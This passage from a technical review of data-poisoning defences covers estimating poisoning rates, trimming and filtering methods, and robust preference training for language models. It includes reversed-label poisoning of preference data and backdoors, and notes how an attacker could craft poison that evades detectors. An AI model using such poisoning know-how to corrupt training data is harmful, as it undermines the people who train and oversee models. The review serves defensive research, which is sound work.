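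An average error of 2.6 points is large compared with the rates a defender is likely to face. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, cite a survey of 57 other anomaly-detection data sets in which the median share of anomalies was 5%. They also describe an earlier method from Perini's group that takes the rate from a similar data set where it is known. This method still relies on outside knowledge, though of a different kind than clean validation data.

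None of the 22 data sets contained deliberate poison. The method assumes that at least some detectors score bad records as unusual and that bad records form groups separate from the good ones. If an attacker copies realistic patients and changes only their doses, this assumption may hold if the detectors take the dose as an input, but not if they use only the patients' characteristics.

### A scaled model of the clean data

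A defender with a good model of the clean data can estimate the rate without modelling the poison. Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara (2026), in *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination*, call their version Hölder–Bayes, after the measure of distance it uses. They scale the clean model's density pθ, which has a total area of 1, down to (1−ε)pθ and fit this smaller curve to the contaminated data. The remaining area, ε, is the estimated poisoning rate.

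Maximum likelihood cannot do this. Multiplying the density by 1−ε lowers the likelihood of every record, so the best fit always has ε = 0. The fit has to penalise a curve that is too high as well as one that is too low. Least squares does both. If f is the density of the contaminated data, the squared difference between the two curves is

∫ ((1−ε)pθ − f)² = (1−ε)²C − 2(1−ε)S + a constant.

Here C is the integral of pθ², which is also the average of pθ over data drawn from the model. S is the average of pθ over the contaminated data, and the defender can estimate it by computing the model's density at each record and taking the mean. For a fixed θ, the expression is lowest when (1−ε)C = S, so the estimate is

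ε* = 1 − S/C.

Hölder–Bayes generalises this by raising the density to a power γ, so that S is the sample mean of pθ^γ and C is its expected value under the model. The quantity to minimise becomes

H = γ(1−ε)^(1+γ) C − (1+γ)(1−ε)^γ S.

Its derivative with respect to ε is

γ(1+γ)(1−ε)^(γ−1) (S − (1−ε)C),

which is zero at the same formula, ε* = 1 − S/C. Least squares is the case γ = 1.

The formula works because poison far from the clean data has almost no density under the model. Such records add nothing to the sum behind S but still count in the number of records, so a poisoning rate of 10% lowers S to 90% of C. Poison closer to the clean data does contribute. If ε0 is the true rate and ρ is the average of pθ^γ over the poisoned records, then S = (1−ε0)C + ε0ρ for a large data set in which pθ matches the clean data. The estimate is therefore

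ε* = ε0(1 − ρ/C).

Poison that resembles clean data makes the estimate too low, as in the earlier discussion of irreducibility. The table shows this for a standard normal model when 10% of the data are poison at a single value. Its columns use the three values of γ that Fujisawa and his co-authors tried. Where the formula gives a negative number, the estimate is zero.

| Distance of the poison from the centre | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
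|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 5.5% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 8.7% | 9.8% |
| 4 | 5.3% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

A larger γ reduces the bias by giving less weight to the density of distant poison, but it also makes the estimate noisier. With 1,000 clean records and a model known exactly, the standard error of ε* is 0.2 percentage points for γ = 0.1, 0.8 for γ = 0.5 and 1.2 for γ = 1. Fujisawa and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations and have no automatic way to choose γ.

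This estimator can detect some poison that leaves no bend in the training-loss curve. In an earlier example, 4% of the answers were two standard deviations too high, and TRIM removed only clean records. With γ = 1 and an accurate model of the clean errors, the scaled model would put the rate at about 3.2%. But with 1,000 records, the standard error would be 1.2 points, so the defender couldn't tell whether there was much poison or hardly any.

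This method relies on a strong assumption about the clean data. Suppose no records are poisoned, but the errors for half the patients are twice as large as those for the other half, and the model assumes one normal distribution for everyone. Even with unlimited data and the best-fitting width, the estimated poisoning rate for γ = 1 is nearly 5%. Fujisawa and colleagues therefore describe ε in real data as the share of records that do not fit the model, which may include genuine records.

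#### Recovery experiments

Hölder–Bayes goes beyond the single estimate ε* by turning H into a joint probability distribution over θ and ε and drawing many pairs of values from it. For each pair, it flags the share ε of records with the lowest density under θ. A record's final score is the fraction of draws that flag it, so the score reflects uncertainty about both the model and the rate.

Fujisawa and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of simulated data, with 1,000 records in each data set and 30 data sets at each poisoning rate. In one, the clean points followed a two-dimensional normal distribution centred at the origin, and the outliers followed one centred at (5, 5). In the other, a linear regression, they replaced some answers with values that were on average six standard deviations too high. The average estimate stayed close to the true rate up to 40% in both. In the regression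 with 40% poison, for example, the estimates averaged 39.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points across data sets.

When the data contained no poison, the estimates averaged 6.1% for the two-dimensional data and 3.5% for the regression. This is partly because a rate cannot be negative, so any uncertainty near zero raises the average. An estimate of 4% from one of these data sets would therefore not be evidence of an attack.

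The uncertainty for a single data set was also large. In one two-dimensional example with 20% poison, the method's 95% interval for the number of outliers ran from 94 to 314 out of 1,000. In a regression example at the same rate, it ran from 137 to 251.

They then poisoned three existing data sets by adding about six standard deviations to a random 20% of the training answers. One contains house prices in California, and the other two, kin8nm and pumadyn-32fh, come from simulated robot arms. After estimating the rate, they removed that share of the records, choosing those the model predicted worst, and refitted an ordinary linear regression. The table gives the root mean squared error on clean test data, averaged over five random splits. The last column shows the error for an oracle that removed the same number of records but took the poisoned ones first.

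| Data set | Estimated rate | Error with nothing removed | Error after removal | Error with the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 24.0% | 1.569 | 1.002 | 0.723 |
| kin8nm | 20.6% | 0.384 | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| pumadyn-32fh | 20.9% | 0.0452 | 0.0266 | 0.0265 |

The estimated rate and the repaired model were almost perfect for the robot arms. For house prices, the estimate was four points too high, probably because a linear model with normal errors does not describe the clean prices well. Both Hölder–Bayes and the oracle removed essentially all the poison from this data set, along with about 660 clean records. The oracle removed clean records at random, while Hölder–Bayes removed the ones with the largest errors. Hölder–Bayes had a much higher test error, which shows how much removing unusual but genuine records can harm a model, though one of the five splits had a large influence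 on the average.

A similar problem appeared on unpoisoned house-price data, where using Hölder–Bayes directly as the regression method raised the root mean squared error from 0.72 to 0.97, although the mean absolute error fell slightly. This suggests it predicted typical houses better and a few extreme ones much worse.

In all these experiments, the poison lay far from the clean data, where the bias formula gives almost no error. Fujisawa and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew the method, or poison at one or two standard deviations, where the table of biases predicts that the estimates would be much too low.

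### Mislabelled preferences

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) had earlier applied the scaled-model idea to preference data in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*. Their method, Hölder-DPO, is a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO) for data with some reversed labels.

For each comparison, the model gives a probability s that the recorded choice is the preferred one. Ordinary DPO minimises the average of −log s, which grows without limit as s approaches zero, so a reversed label that the model strongly contradicts keeps pulling on the fit. Hölder-DPO instead minimises the average of

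−(1+γ)s^γ + γs^(1+γ).

A comparison's influence on this loss includes the factor s^γ, which goes to zero as s does, so labels to which the model assigns a very low probability can have almost no effect on training. After training, the defender estimates the share of wrong labels and flags that share of the comparisons, starting with the lowest s. The method assumes that a model of the true preferences would give reversed labels a probability close to zero. That is reasonable when one response is clearly better but not when people are divided. If 60% of people prefer a response, the opposite choice has a probability of 40%.

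#### The formula for the share of wrong labels

In Hölder–Bayes, C comes from the model alone. For a language model, this integral covers all possible prompts and responses, so nobody can compute it. Fujisawa and colleagues replaced it with an average over the same contaminated comparisons used for S. The ratio S/C then becomes the sum of s^γ divided by the sum of s^(1+γ). Since s is at most 1, this ratio is at least 1, and the estimated rate would never be above zero.

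To correct this, they multiply the ratio by the average of s:

ε̂ = 1 − (average of s) × (sum of s^γ) / (sum of s^(1+γ)).

The printed formula takes the smaller of this value and zero, but it must be meant to take the larger. The estimate is exact if s is 1 for every correct label and 0 for every wrong one. If 20% of the labels are wrong, for example, the average of s is then 0.8 and the ratio is 1, so the estimate is 20%.

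With less extreme probabilities, the formula mainly measures how much s varies. Suppose no labels are wrong, but half the comparisons are clear cases with s = 0.95 and half are close calls with s = 0.6. The estimate is 8.8% at γ = 2, the setting used in most of the experiments, and 17.7% at γ = 8. If the model has learned nothing and s is 0.5 everywhere, the estimate is zero however many labels are wrong. The correction keeps the result between 0 and 1, but the formula no longer follows directly from the scaled-model derivation.

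#### Controlled tests

In one test, the researchers built 10,000 preference pairs from the openings of film reviews. A language model, GPT2-large, wrote several continuations of each opening, and a separate sentiment classifier decided which of two continuations was more positive. The researchers reversed 10% to 40% of the labels at random and trained GPT2-large on the resulting pairs. The estimates were accurate up to a true rate of 20% but levelled off above that.

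They also varied γ at a true rate of 40%. Precision in the table is the share of flagged comparisons whose labels were wrong.

| γ | Estimated rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 64% |
| 2 | 23.7% | 93% |
| 4 | 30.8% | 89% |
| 6 | 41.2% | 83% |
| 8 | 43.8% | 79% |

The best estimate came from γ = 6, but a defender without clean data could not have known this. In effect, the defender has to choose γ instead of ε̂. The trained model depended less on γ than the estimate did. The model's average reward, the classifier's measure of how positive its texts were, ranged from 0.90 to 0.96 across the table, and with γ = 2 Hölder-DPO did better than the competing methods at every noise rate.

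The other main test used Golden HH, a set of 42,500 conversations with an AI assistant in which GPT-4 outputs replace low-quality human-preferred responses. Fujisawa and colleagues report almost perfect estimates for two small language models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Phi-2, with up to 40% of the labels reversed. This data set is probably easier because the preferred response often comes from a much stronger model, so few comparisons are close. All the wrong labels in these tests were reversed at random rather than chosen by an attacker.

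#### The Anthropic HH data set

Fujisawa and colleagues then applied the method, without reversing any labels, to the Anthropic HH data, a widely used collection of human judgements about helpful and harmless responses. Using Phi-2, they estimated that about 25% of the comparisons were mislabelled. This is plausible, because earlier studies had reported that over 25% of the feedback was inconsistent.

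However, inconsistent feedback is not necessarily wrong. In two flagged comparisons shown in the paper, users ask how to snort cocaine and where to hide a camera among another person's belongings. In each case, both responses give some help, and the annotator preferred the less informative one. Fujisawa and colleagues count these labels as errors because the other response is more helpful, but an annotator judging harmlessness would have had good reason to make the same choice. The researchers acknowledge that their method treats the majority's opinion as the truth and minority opinions as noise, which they consider unsuitable for some subjects.

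Removing the flagged comparisons improved responses for every training method tested, with GPT-4 as the judge. Ordinary DPO on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO on the original data. This is good evidence that the flagged comparisons were unhelpful for training, but it does not confirm the 25% estimate. Removing 15% or 35% might have helped as much, and close calls may be less useful for training even when their labels are right.

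### Predicting accuracy on clean data

Chang, Dost and colleagues (2023), in *Poison is Not Traceless*, test only whether a data set is poisoned. Their detector, DIVA, predicts how accurate a classifier trained on the data set would be on clean test data, and compares this with the classifier's accuracy on the data set itself. A successful attack on general accuracy should make the predicted clean accuracy low but leave accuracy on the data set high.

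DIVA learns to make this prediction from other data sets.

1. Collect data sets from other tasks, and keep a clean test set for each.
2. Make copies of each training set with different amounts of poison or random label noise.
3. Describe each copy with complexity measures, numbers that capture how hard its classes are to separate.
4. Train a classifier on each copy and record its accuracy on the clean test set.
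5. Fit a ridge regression that predicts this accuracy from the complexity measures.

For a new data set, the defender computes the same measures and uses them to predict the clean accuracy. If the classifier's accuracy on the new data exceeds the prediction by more than a chosen threshold, DIVA classifies the data set as poisoned. The defender needs no clean examples from the new task but has to assume that the relation between complexity and accuracy is the same as in the earlier tasks.

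Chang and colleagues tested this on ten real data sets, predicting the accuracy on each from the other nine, with three attacks on two-class problems. The typical error in the predicted accuracy averaged 10 to 12 percentage points and reached 25 points in the worst cases. Their example threshold is 4.5 points for a classifier with 90% accuracy, so prediction errors alone could often trigger or hide an alarm. DIVA gave a randomly chosen poisoned data set a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one 76% and 78% of the time for two of the attacks and 60% for the third, compared with 50% by chance. The third figure is lower partly because that attack did little damage to half the data sets.

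In tests on synthetic data, DIVA detected poisoning more often when the rate was higher. With a threshold that cleared 98% of clean data sets, it detected only 12% of data sets with 5% poison and 28% of those with 10%, but 66% of those with 40%. Ordinary labelling mistakes also caused false alarms. When 20% of the labels were wrong at random, DIVA reported poison in 28% of the unpoisoned data sets.

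Even a perfect version of DIVA would not give the poisoning rate, because it measures how much damage the poison does. A few well-chosen poisoned records could produce the same gap in accuracy as many nearly harmless ones. A backdoor, which leaves accuracy on clean data intact, would produce almost no gap.

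## Defences that need no estimate of the rate

A defender who wants an accurate model does not always need to know how much of the data is poisoned. Some defences compare the results they get at many assumed rates. Others use different knowledge, such as how widely clean records vary, and still others limit the damage each poisoned record can do.

### Comparing answers at many assumed rates

Jain and colleagues start with any robust estimator that takes an assumed rate ε̂ and has a known error bound f. If ε̂ is at least the true rate ε, the estimate x(ε̂) is within f(ε̂) of the true value. If ε̂ is too low, the estimate may be arbitrarily wrong. Because f grows with ε̂, the defender wants the smallest ε̂ that is at least ε, but cannot tell which one that is.

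However, the answers at all sufficiently high rates are close to the truth and therefore close to each other. The method uses this fact.

1. Make a grid of rates. Start at the highest rate the estimator can tolerate, which is below one half, and keep dividing by a constant such as 1.1 or 2.
2. Run the estimator at every rate on the grid.
3. Choose the smallest rate ε̂ whose answer agrees with the answer at every larger rate β. Two answers agree if the distance between them is at most f(ε̂) + f(β).

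The error of the chosen answer is at most three times the bound at the right rate. Let ε⁺ be the smallest rate on the grid that is at least ε. For every larger rate β, the answers x(ε⁺) and x(β) are within f(ε⁺) and f(β) of the truth, respectively, so they differ by at most f(ε⁺) + f(β). Therefore ε⁺ passes the test in step 3, and the chosen rate c is at most ε⁺. Since c also passes the test, x(c) is within f(c) + f(ε⁺) of x(ε⁺), which is within f(ε⁺) of the truth. The total error is at most f(c) + 2f(ε⁺), which is at most 3f(ε⁺).

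A variant reduces the factor from three to two. It draws a region of radius f(β) around each answer x(β), finds the smallest rate for which the regions at that rate and all higher rates share a common point, and returns such a point. This is easy to compute when the answer is a single number but can be hard in other settings.

No method can guarantee an error within a factor below two of the error bound at the true rate. Suppose the bounds at two candidate rates are 0.01 and 1, and the corresponding estimates are 1.01 and 0. The true value may be 1, which is within both bounds, or −1, which is within only the second. A final estimate close enough to 1 to meet the guarantee if the true value is 1 is nearly 2 away from −1, which is almost twice the bound that applies if the true value is −1.

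Suppose the clean values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 4% of the records are poison, all with the value 10. Suppose also that there are enough records to make sampling error negligible. The estimator is a trimmed mean, which drops a share ε̂ of the records at each end and averages the rest. Its error is largest when all the poison lies far out on one side, and this worst case gives the bounds in the table. The last column is for poison with the value 5 instead of 10.

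| Assumed rate | Error bound | Answer with poison at 10 | Answer with poison at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.333 | 0.180 |
| 0.02 | 0.050 | 0.258 | 0.154 |
| 0.04 | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.093 |
| 0.08 | 0.173 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| 0.16 | 0.336 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| 0.32 | 0.752 | 0.054 | 0.054 |

With the poison at 10, the answers at rates 0.01 and 0.04 differ by 0.240, but their bounds add up to only 0.120, so 0.01 fails the test. The rate 0.02 also fails, because its answer differs from the one at 0.04 by 0.165 and their bounds add up to only 0.143. The method therefore chooses 0.04, the true rate.

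With the poison at 5, the method chooses the rate 0.01, which passes every comparison. The error at this rate is 0.180, worse than the 0.093 at the true rate but well within the guarantee of 0.279. The chosen rate is only a quarter of the true one, so it is not an estimate of ε. It is low because the remaining poison does too little damage to make the answer at 0.01 fail a comparison with the others.

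The main obstacle in practice is that the defender must know f. In the example, f depends on the clean data having a standard deviation of 1. A rough value of f is sometimes enough. Jain and colleagues estimate the probability that two nodes in a random network are linked. Their f depends on that probability, so they first run the estimator at the highest rate and use its crude answer to bound f.

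As with confidence intervals, the defender still cannot tell how accurate the answer is, because 3f(ε⁺) depends on the unknown rate.

Jain and colleagues cover estimating distributions and their parameters, and leave regression as an open problem. Their proof uses only distances, so it would apply to a regression method with a known bound on the error in its coefficients. TRIM has no such bound because its guarantee limits only the loss.

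### Knowing the spread instead of the rate

If the defender knows how much the clean data vary, a simpler method can estimate their mean. The method, described by Jain and colleagues, repeatedly removes the record furthest from the mean of the remaining records until their variance is acceptable. Its error is on the order of the clean standard deviation times √ε, the same order as for a trimmed mean with a known poisoning rate.

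Suppose 960 clean records have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and 40 poisoned records have the value 10. The variance of the whole set is 4.8. A defender who stops when the variance falls to 1.5 removes 36 records, all of them poisoned. The remaining four shift the mean by 0.04, down from 0.40. If the poison had the value 2, the initial variance would be 1.1, so the defender would remove nothing and accept an error of 0.08 in the mean.

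A wrong value for the spread can do as much harm as a wrong rate. If the clean standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, the same defender would remove about a quarter of an unpoisoned data set before the variance fell to 1.5.

Jain and colleagues prove that the defender needs at least one of the two pieces of knowledge. The earlier data set, with 90% zeros and 10% positive values, may come from a source that produces only zeros. The source then has zero spread, so an error proportional to the spread must be zero and the only acceptable answer is 0. But the data set may also contain no poison. Then ε is zero and the only acceptable answer is the average of the recorded values, which is positive, so no single answer is acceptable in both cases.

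When data have many variables, a filter can find the direction in which they vary most, remove the points furthest out in that direction, and repeat until the variance is no larger than clean data would produce. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, tested two such filters on 500 records with 500 variables. Clean data of this shape will by chance have a variance of about 4 in some direction, even if every variable has a variance of 1. The original filters use a much lower stopping threshold (1.69 for an assumed rate of 0.1), so they kept deleting good records. Their average errors were 13.5 and 20.8, compared with 2.5 for the ordinary mean. After Anderson and Phillips raised the threshold to about 6, the errors fell to 1.07 and 1.04, roughly what the clean records alone would give.

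They then fixed the true rate at 0.20 and varied the assumed rate from 0.01 to 0.46, using four combinations of clean data and corruption. The corrected filters' error barely changed. In one filter, the assumed rate only slightly changes which points count as extreme. In the other, quantum entropy scoring, it sets how many points the filter removes in each round, so a lower rate leads to more rounds. The variance threshold determines when both filters stop. Quantum entropy scoring with an extra rule that made it stop early did get worse when the assumed rate was too low, as did a method that uses gradient descent to reweight the records. Neither got worse when the assumed rate was too high.

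Two other estimators remove a total amount fixed by the assumed rate. One trims each variable separately, and the other drops the points furthest from a rough first estimate. In two of the four settings, both got worse as the assumed rate rose and eventually did worse than the ordinary mean. TRIM resembles them in this respect.

All these tests used normally distributed clean data. When Anderson and Phillips mixed numerical representations of dog photographs into those of cat photographs, they had to estimate the spread from the contaminated data. The filter that checks one direction at a time then failed badly, while quantum entropy scoring still performed best. A defence that tolerates a wrong rate is therefore of little use if its model of the clean data is poor.

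### BayesClean

The regression defence BayesClean estimates the spread from the contaminated data itself. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues designed it for attacks whose poison stays close to the clean data.

1. Fit a Bayesian linear regression to all the records. For each record, it gives a predicted answer and a standard deviation σ, which combines the noise in the data with the uncertainty about the model's coefficients.
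2. Accept records whose answers lie within 0.5σ of the prediction.
3. Flag those between 0.5σ and 1.5σ for inspection, and reject those further away.
4. Train the final model on the accepted records.

In the experiments, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues rejected the flagged records too. They used the same two cutoffs for every data set and poisoning rate. Poison that disagrees with the clean data raises the estimated noise, which widens the accepted band.

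These cutoffs need no assumed rate, but they still determine how much clean data the defence discards. If the errors in an unpoisoned data set are normally distributed, 62% of the records lie more than half a standard deviation from the prediction. In the earlier example, where the model predicts the same number for everyone and 4% of the answers are far too high, the poison makes σ nearly three times as large. BayesClean then rejects all the poison and about 23% of the clean records. Such losses often do little harm to a linear model, because they fall on both sides of its line, but they may matter more if the data set is small or includes a rare group of patients. These figures are based on the written description of the method. The printed formula is slightly different and compares the absolute size of an answer with the absolute value of the band's upper edge.

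Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested BayesClean on four data sets, with poison making up as much as 45% of the training data. At low rates, it was competitive with the other defences against attacks designed only to do damage. It did better than most of them at poisoning rates above 20% to 30%, even when the attacker tried to avoid detection. With neural networks, it was again most useful at high rates against such attacks, but defences generally worked less well and sometimes increased the error.

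The comparison does not show that BayesClean beats TRIM with a well-chosen rate. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues made every competing defence that needs a rate reject 40% of the records, whatever the true poisoning rate. That is far too much when 5% of the records are poisoned and too little when 45% are. They also scaled each data set using the mean and standard deviation of its clean records, which a real defender would not know.

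### Sifting out a clean subset

A defender who could find a few hundred clean records inside the contaminated data could use them for validation. This is easier than finding all the poison, because the defender can leave out any doubtful record. Zeng and colleagues note that some defences need a trusted set smaller than 1% of the training data.

Ordinary outlier detectors did not solve even this easier problem in the tests. For one backdoor attack that changes only pixels, 90% of the images in the attacked class were clean, but a detector that chose the images closest to a typical example of the class selected only poisoned ones.

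Meta-Sift, by Zeng and colleagues, looks for a split of the data in which a model trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other. If the first part is clean, the model should do badly on poisoned records, which contradict what it has learned. Trying every split is impossible, so Meta-Sift learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each record.

1. Train a classifier briefly on all the data.
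2. Train a small second network that turns each record's loss into a weight. Adjust the two networks together so that the classifier fits the high-weight records and has a high loss on the low-weight ones.
3. Repeat this with several random starts, apply random changes to the images, and combine the resulting weights.
4. Take the same number of highest-weight images from each class.

With Meta-Sift, the defender chooses how many images to take and needs to know only that the poisoning rate is below one half. Zeng and colleagues tested it on four image collections and twelve attack settings, and report that it selected only clean images under a wide range of attacks. Defences that used these images worked at least as well as those that used randomly chosen clean images.

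Using such a subset to choose ε̂ for TRIM would be riskier. The weights depend on the loss, so the selected records are likely to be typical. As with a median validation loss, the defender could then trim too many unusual patients without noticing. Meta-Sift also selects images by class, so it would need changes to work for regression. It also relies on a form of separation between clean and poisoned data, which an attacker could try to defeat by creating poison that a model trained on clean data predicts well.

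A sifted subset could also serve as the clean data for detectors that need trusted data but not a rate. One is ASSET, which Minzhou Pan, Yi Zeng and co-authors published in 2023. It trains a model to have a low loss on a small clean set and a high loss on the whole training set. Clean training records resemble the clean set, so the two aims cancel out on those records but not on the poisoned ones. ASSET then uses the resulting losses to decide how many records to remove.

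### Partitioning and voting

A defender can also limit the influence of poison without trying to find it. In 2020, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed deep partition aggregation, which divides the training set into many separate parts, trains a classifier on each part, and combines their predictions by vote. An inserted record goes into only one part, so it can change only one vote.

Suppose 35 classifiers vote for one class and 15 for another. Each poisoned record can move one vote from the first class to the second, which reduces the lead of 20 by two. Nine poisoned records therefore cannot change the result, whatever they contain. The defender can calculate this limit for each prediction without assuming a poisoning rate, but still has to judge whether the attacker could have inserted more records than that.

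Levine and Feizi guaranteed at least half the test predictions against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST (0.8% of the training set), but against only nine on CIFAR-10 (0.02%). On harder tasks, the training set can't be split into as many parts, because each part must contain enough data to train a classifier.

For regression, the defender can take the median of the models' predictions. If an attacker corrupts k of 101 models, the median stays between the values that would have ranked 51 − k and 51 + k without poison. But a linear regression on the 177 features of the Warfarin data needs at least 178 records to determine its coefficients, so a set of 1,040 records would allow only five parts. A median of five predictions withstands two corrupted models, so three well-placed poisoned records could defeat it, and 4% poison is about 40 records.

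### The cost of a wrong rate in preference training

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) measured how much using the wrong poisoning rate degrades training on preference data. They removed the comparisons that could do the most harm if someone had reversed their labels, without trying to identify the wrong labels.

For the simple models analysed, reversing a comparison's label changes its contribution to the training gradient by a fixed amount. This amount depends on how different the two responses are, not on which one is labelled as preferred, so the defender can rank all the comparisons by it before training. Hard trimming removes the K highest-ranked comparisons, where K is the largest number of reversed labels the defender expects. Soft trimming keeps them but lowers their weights, with the largest reductions for the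 highest-ranked.

The main experiment used 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a collection based on Reddit posts. With K set to 48,000, hard trimming discarded 30% of the data. Soft trimming left the highest-ranked comparison with 9% of its weight and the last of the 48,000 with nearly all of it, which removed about 19% of the data's total weight. The table shows how far each trained model's choices among 100 candidate responses were from those of a model trained on all the data with correct labels, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (lower is better). The last column shows a method that removes no data but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point.

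| Reversed labels | No defence | Hard trimming | Soft trimming | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.069 |
| 30%, at random | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.037 | 0.087 |
| 30%, highest-ranked | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 | 0.109 |
| 30%, targeted | 0.289 | 0.335 | 0.320 | 0.130 |

On clean data, soft trimming did less than half as much harm as hard trimming. Hard trimming was much better when the attacker had reversed exactly the comparisons it removed, since the only remaining harm was the loss of good data. Against random errors, both helped only slightly.

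The targeted attack chose labels that together pushed the model towards a particular goal, and hard trimming removed only 42% of them. Trimming reduced the share of reversed labels from 30% to about 25%, yet the model ended up further from the clean model than with no defence. Even the correct rate did not help in this case, because the defence removed the wrong comparisons.

Another method in the study corrects the loss for a known share of random reversals. Yang and colleagues gave it the true rate, and it was the best method against random errors, with a divergence of 0.010. But against the targeted attack its divergence was 1.079, nearly four times as high as with no defence.

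In another test, they applied a targeted attack to 20% of 6,000 comparisons from each of three data sets and varied the assumed rate from 0 to 32%. On Stanford Human Preferences, the divergence with hard trimming alone rose from 0.074 at an assumed rate of zero to 0.089 at 32%. With the penalty added, the divergence fell from 0.039 to 0.036 over the same range. Adding the penalty therefore mattered far more than choosing the right rate, though in the first experiment the penalty made results worse when the data were clean.

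Yang and colleagues also chose the best assumed rate for each of nine runs by comparing the results with a model trained on correct labels, which a real defender would not have. For hard trimming alone, the best rate was zero in eight runs and 2% in the other. With the penalty, it was 32% in eight runs and 4% in the other. The true rate was 20% in every run, and Yang and colleagues caution that the rate chosen this way does not estimate the number of reversed labels.
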